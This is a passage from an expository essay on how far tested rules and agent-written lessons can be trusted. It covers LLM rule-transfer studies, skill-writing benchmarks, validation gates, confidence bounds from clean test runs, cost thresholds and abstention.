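Two of the ten models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, scored almost the same on direct solving (91.6% and 90.2%) but 15 points apart on transfer (86.9% and 72.0%). When the largest number in each new problem had 13 digits, their transfer scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right expression more than 85% of the time.

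Barman and colleagues count these failures against the models because they consider applying a rule reliably to be part of having it. But by ordinary standards, someone who writes (a − b − c)d and then makes a slip while multiplying 13-digit numbers has understood the problem. Qwen3-32B wrote the right expression for 191 problems. It then answered 181 of them correctly with ordinary numbers and 90 with very large ones, although the same rule applied in both cases. Giving the models a calculator would distinguish a weak grasp of the rule from weak arithmetic.

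Their test of repeated steps gives clearer evidence. The models received a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and had to record the state after every step. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B gave the right sum in 90 of 100 problems, but recorded the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote down a zero at every step and then gave the correct answer, 96,460. It had evidently found the sum by some other method.

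The team acknowledges several limits. The models received the letters ready-made, so they never had to decide which details to abstract away. The problems are a curated sample that may have appeared in pretraining, and no independent person has reviewed the new versions. The researchers also switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning and capped the length of answers. The models have at most 70 billion parameters and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

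Kripke's argument also applies to this test, because 214 pairs are still a finite set, and it applies equally to people. No test can exclude every rival rule, but a test can exclude the rivals that someone has thought of, as the controls for the email lesson do.

### Writing a skill that works again

In the ARC puzzles, the solver uses its rule at once, but an agent that writes down a lesson needs it to work later, for a reader that did not see the original case. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, April 2026) tests this with *skills*, documents that set out when to use a procedure, its steps and the knowledge it requires. The benchmark has 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms and checking software for known vulnerabilities, and 100 instances in total, each with different data. For each task, a model writes skills from one instance, and a separate agent, always running Claude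 Sonnet 4.6, then uses them on all the task's instances.

The researchers chose tasks that this agent usually fails without help but can solve with skills written by people. They compared four ways of generating skills, each with six models.

| What the agent received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No skills | 10.2% |
| Skills written in a single pass | 30.4% |
| Skills the model revised after trying them | 31.1% |
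| Skills revised with hints from a teacher | 27.5% |
| Skills written through a structured series of steps | 27.3% |
| Skills written by people | 74.5% |

The comparison includes no irrelevant skills, so some of the improvement over 10.2% could come from having any guidance. But the agent had guidance in both cases, so skills written by people must have done much better than skills written by models because of what the documents contain. Ready-made scripts may explain part of the difference, since about a third of the human-written skills included them and the models' skills almost never did.

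The models' skills worked about as well on new instances as on the one they came from, so the models had missed something that every instance needed rather than memorised the original case. This result differs from that of the agents that repaired their own failures without improving on held-out tasks, probably because all instances of a task here share one procedure.

On office tasks, skills that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from one instance led to a 56.7% success rate, compared with 23.3% for skills from three instances and 27.8% for skills from five. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model looking at several instances writes broader but vaguer advice. A second example usually helps, as it did when Gick and Holyoak's students read two stories and saw what they had in common. This comparison points the other way, but it covers only three tasks, so it is weak evidence.

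### Whether right answers should count without the right rule

One argument for counting them is that the designers partly choose which rule is "right". A few examples fit many rules, and Beger and colleagues do not call the unintended ones incorrect. They also accept that unfamiliar patterns can be valuable, as when a program finds regularities in protein sequences that no person had noticed. Stating a rule is also a separate skill from using it. People speak grammatically without being able to explain their grammar, and nearly a fifth of the human solvers' correct grids came with no usable rule.

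A system that gets the right answer from the wrong rule may fail on the next case. The CoinRun agent, for example, did well only until researchers moved the coin. People who work with a system also need to predict what it will do, which is hard if it relies on features they cannot see or would never consider.

If two rules give the same answer in every case that will arise, the choice between them makes no practical difference. To object to an unintended rule, a tester therefore needs a case in which it gives the wrong answer, and can often construct one. In another ConceptARC puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the rarest colour numbers in order and chose the second smallest, which happened to be the middle colour. Renumbering the colours could change its answer, although the row would look the same to a person. If a test includes a renumbered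 row on which this shortcut fails, the shortcut will lose marks even when only answers are scored.

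## How much reliance a tested rule deserves

No set of tests excludes every rival rule, so someone who has tested a rule still has to decide whether to act on it. The decision depends on three things:

- how often the rule is right within its scope
- whether the new case lies within that scope
- how much a mistake would cost

A rule that is right 99% of the time within its scope can still be a poor guide outside that scope, or when one mistake would outweigh 99 successes.

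### What a clean record shows

Suppose the writer of the misdirected email believes that the mail program always suggests the most recently used contact. The writer tests this rule on ten pairs of names, and it is right every time. If the rule fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, it will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A rule that fails half the time would pass all ten tests only about once in a thousand, so the writer can dismiss that possibility. But a rule that fails 10% of the time would pass all ten 35% of the time.

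By convention, statisticians keep every value of p that would produce such a run at least 5% of the time. The largest one solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a rule passes all n of its tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 95% after one test, 26% after ten and about 1% after 300. For more than about 30 tests, 3/n is a good approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

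*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the bound to plan small medical trials. Up to 31% of patients who start on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients receive a protective treatment along with the drug and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. That result justifies a larger trial but doesn't show that the treatment is safe.

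The case that suggested the rule does not count as a test, because the writer chose the rule to fit it. If the rule fails and the writer repairs it, the count of tests starts again from zero.

A clean record is also much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones. Kaur compares pairs of failure rates in which one is half the other. A run of 520 clean tests is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so it hardly distinguishes those two rates.

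### What a mistake costs

Suppose that applying a rule brings a gain g when the rule is right and a loss l when it is wrong, compared with not applying it. If the rule has a chance q of being right, the expected benefit is qg − (1 − q)l. This is positive only if

q > l/(g + l)

Suppose checking a filled-in address takes ten seconds, and a wrong address wastes an hour. A check that finds a mistake saves 3,590 seconds, and one that finds nothing wastes 10. So checking saves time on average if more than one check in 360 finds a mistake. The opposite rule, "send without checking", saves time on average only if more than 99.7% of checks would have found nothing. A cautious rule can therefore be worth following on little evidence, while a rule that permits skipping a safeguard needs a long record.

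Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value.

To combine the threshold with the bound, we can require the upper bound on the failure rate to be below g/(g + l).

| Loss divided by gain | The rule must be right more than | Clean tests needed |
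|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the time | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 29 |
| 99 | 99% | 299 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the error rate must be below 10%. With no failures, 28 tests give an upper bound of 10.1% on the error rate, and 29 give 9.8%. If one test fails, meeting the limit takes 46 tests in all. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes this kind of requirement for software that reads financial documents. The software may process a document automatically only if the upper bound on its error rate meets a limit set in advance. Srivastava (2026) also requires the limit to be chosen before testing in *R-BED*, a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy AI systems. If the bound exceeds the limit, the claim that the system is good enough remains unresolved, and nobody may treat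 the system as safe by default.

The bound requires twenty-nine tests because it uses no background knowledge. Chemists, who have such knowledge, are content with one sample of a new element. Someone with a prior belief can instead calculate the chance that the rule will be right about the next case and check whether it exceeds the 90% threshold. With the flat prior Beta(1, 1), this takes nine clean tests. It takes 81 with Beta(10, 10), for a mixed kind, and only one with Beta(0.1, 0.1), for a nearly uniform kind. Anyone who acts after one test is therefore relying mostly on the prior.

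### Cases unlike the tests

The bound assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a rule about filled-in fields has passed 300 tests, all on emails, so its failure rate there is at most about 1%. Its owner then begins to use it for online orders as well, which make up 20% of the new cases. The email tests are compatible with any failure rate for orders, including 100%. The bound for the new mixture is therefore

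0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

Another 3,000 clean tests on emails would lower this bound only to about 20.1%. If all the new cases are orders, the bound is 100%, however many emails the rule has handled correctly.

This example illustrates a general limit on how much the failure rate can rise. Suppose the share of any set of situations is at most δ higher among the new cases than among the tests. Then the failure rate can rise by at most δ, provided that the rule's answer and the right answer for each situation stay the same. Here δ is 20 percentage points. Estimating δ requires knowledge of the new cases, which the old tests cannot provide. To trust the rule with orders, its owner needs either tests on orders or a well-supported reason, such as a determination, to think that orders and emails are alike in the relevant respect.

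Conditions can also change within a domain, for instance when the mail program gets an update. Srivastava proposes recording which components each piece of evidence depends on, such as the model, its instructions or its tools. By default, a major change to a component that the evidence critically depends on invalidates the evidence, while a small patch to that component only requires a review. Srivastava has not yet tested whether the procedure leads to better decisions.

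### Accepting only lessons that improve results

An agent can test a lesson before storing it, a check called a *validation gate*. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) applies one to a short list of skills for an agent that works with electronic health records. After each batch of practice tasks, a language model proposes up to four changes to the list. The agent then attempts up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which it had failed and half of which it had solved, with the current list and with each proposed version. The system accepts a change only if it fixes more tasks than it breaks and causes no more failures among the previously solved tasks than the current list does.

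The table shows accuracy on held-out tasks of familiar types, with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the agent.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6% |
| One proposed change per batch, accepted without a gate | 40.1% |
| Four proposed changes per batch, accepted without a gate | 63.5% |
| All tests run, but a random change accepted | 67.2% |
| Full method | 88.8% |

The fourth row shows that the extra computing does not explain the improvement. The agent has to use the test results.

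The gate did less for new types of task. When Moll and colleagues added it to five other methods of learning from experience, all five improved on familiar types, by 1.6 to 15.0 percentage points, but the average change on new types was −0.1 points. We would expect this from the argument about emails and orders, since the gate tested the lessons only on familiar types. The full method did raise accuracy on new types from 8.7% to 56.3%, which Moll and colleagues attribute to combining the gate with a small list from which the system can also remove skills. However, the results on new types varied a lot between runs, and the method had no clear lead on new types in a second version of the benchmark. Its skills also lowered accuracy on a third health-records benchmark from 51.5% to 47.2%, because that benchmark requires the agent to call its tools differently.

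Other systems benefit from gates too. *MultiEvoSkill* (2026) applies five checks to each change, and removing any one of them lowered performance by 1.46 to 14.74 points. In *PREPING* (2026), an agent practises on tasks it invents, and the paper attributes the validator's main benefit to keeping unfiltered practice runs out of memory. But a gate can only reject bad lessons, so the system still needs a source of good ones. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had agents learn only from failures, the system with a validation gate had steadier scores on held-out tasks than the other two systems but still gained little.

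A gate also becomes less reliable when a system uses the same validation tasks repeatedly. Suppose a new version of an agent solves nine tasks that the old version failed and fails one that the old version solved. If the change made no real difference, a result at least this good would occur about 1% of the time. That is fairly convincing for one comparison. But a search that tries eight changes in each of 200 rounds makes 1,600 comparisons, and if every change were useless, about 17 would still pass by luck. Later proposals can also adapt to the quirks of the validation tasks.

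Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, ran such a search to improve a program that classifies types of forest. Over 30 runs, a gate that accepted the best-scoring change in each round let through 75 changes that brought no real improvement, nearly 20% of the changes it accepted. Their corrected gate, REUSE, let through none. It returns to the search only which change it accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible acceptance histories grows. The final programs were about equally good under both gates, so the false acceptances did little damage here. They would matter more if each accepted change could introduce a risk that the score didn't measure.

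### Storing conditions with a lesson

A lesson that has passed a test still needs a statement of when it applies, and the agent has to check each new case against it. Similarity alone is a poor check. *MUSE* (2026), a memory system for scientific coding agents, has a language model select stored experience and add advice on using it. On one benchmark, this produced correct code 79.5% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the system supplied the most similar experience. The comparison does not separate the benefit of better selection from that of the advice.

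*CORTEX* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2026) proposes stricter checks, based on a distinction between two things an agent can learn from a completed task. A *pattern* keeps the facts that determined the result and drops the rest. It can justify the same conclusion in a new case, but only if that case matches its premises. A *strategy* is a procedure that may be useful for other kinds of task. It can guide the search for an answer but cannot justify one.

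In their example, a service is open to people aged 50 or over, and a new version of the rules lowers the limit to 45. A person aged 47 was ineligible before and is eligible now. The same is true of a person aged 48, so the agent can reuse its earlier conclusion after checking that the rules and facts match. If a third version then raises the limit to 49, the old conclusion no longer applies to either person. Identifying the current version and fixing the facts before comparing versions remains useful, and may also help with tax rules or software licences.

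Keerthana and Gupta tested CORTEX on 1,000 invented cases involving changes to medical guidelines and insurance policies. The full system gave the expected answer in every case. When they stopped it from enforcing expiry dates, it was right in only 409 of the 500 medical cases and 399 of the 500 policy cases. This supports storing at least the expiry dates, although the expected answers came from the same interpretation of the source documents that CORTEX used.

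The evidence for transferring strategies is weaker. In one test, the agent carried a strategy from four families of rules to a fifth and answered all 100 new cases correctly, but a program that started afresh each time did the same with less work. The strategy didn't reduce accuracy, but the cases were too easy to show a benefit. The 1,000 cases also came from only eight families. If the cases were independent, having no failures would put the failure rate below 0.3%, but if a rule tends to succeed or fail on a whole family at once, they are closer to eight tests, and the bound is 31%.

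### Searching for counterexamples

Random tests are an inefficient way to discover that a rule is missing a condition. Kaur's calculations show how much more a well-chosen test can reveal. Suppose an unsafe system would fail a test 90% of the time and an acceptable one would fail it 10% of the time. Passing once multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If the unsafe system fails ordinary tests once in 1,000 tries and the acceptable one fails once in 2,000, it takes about 4,400 clean tests to change the odds as much. Even a hard test doesn't help distinguish the two systems if both would fail it equally often.

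The same is true of lessons. Testing a lesson on one web search can reveal a dropped condition that testing it on a hundred more emails would not. But deliberately chosen cases are not a random sample of future ones, so passing 29 of them does not show that the failure rate in ordinary use is below 10%. A tester therefore needs both deliberately chosen and randomly sampled cases.

*SCALE* (Su, 2026) combines a small neural network with a language model that proposes general concepts from past experience. Each concept lists required and excluded properties and must pass a test on positive and negative cases. In one run, a simulated robot learned to avoid contact with fragments that were rigid, sharp and likely to touch it. After the robot encountered sharp, flexible fragments, the language model proposed dropping "rigid", and the broader concept passed the test. Sharp glass and stone alone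 could not have given the model a reason to drop that condition, because both are rigid.

Another of Su's experiments shows that a useful concept can still be too broad. Su gave the network difficult situations, 150 in each of ten runs, with and without cues from concepts it had learned. The cues raised accuracy from 35.33% to 42.53%, but they also raised the share of harmless situations it flagged as hazardous from 60.43% to 70.97%. That might be a good trade if a false alarm causes a short detour and a missed hazard breaks the robot, but not if every alarm stops a production line. The system with learned concepts scored 94.83% on ordinary held-out situations in the same experiment, so a test without the difficult cases would have hidden the problem.

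### When the conditions are unknown

When an agent cannot tell whether a condition holds, CORTEX marks the condition "unknown" rather than false. If the missing fact is critical, the agent asks for more information or passes the case to someone else.

A rule is less likely to be right when a new case may fall outside its scope. Suppose a rule is right 98% of the time within its scope and always fails outside it, and there is a 90% chance that the new case is within scope. The chance that the rule is right is then 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88%. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, relying on the rule is worthwhile only if that chance is above 90%. The rule falls short here, but it would qualify if the agent could confirm that the case was within scope, because the chance would then be 98%.

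Declining to answer also has a downside. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) discusses a rule that Chow published in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0 for a right answer and c for abstaining, a system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c. This is the same threshold as before, because answering instead of abstaining gains c when right and loses 1 − c when wrong. With c = 0.2, the decision depends only on whether the chance is above 80%, so it is the same at 88% and 96%.

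Language models often have no incentive to abstain. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model loses nothing by guessing, so it should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a way to train models to follow such targets, after an earlier method had failed to make their behavior change with the target.

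When an agent can't tell whether a lesson applies, what it should do depends on the lesson. Suppose it is about to place a pharmacy order and can't find out whether the order can be cancelled. It doesn't know whether the lesson about irreversible acts applies, but it should read the dose anyway, because that takes ten seconds. If its memory also contains a permission to order without asking, and it can't tell whether the permission covers medicines, it should ask.
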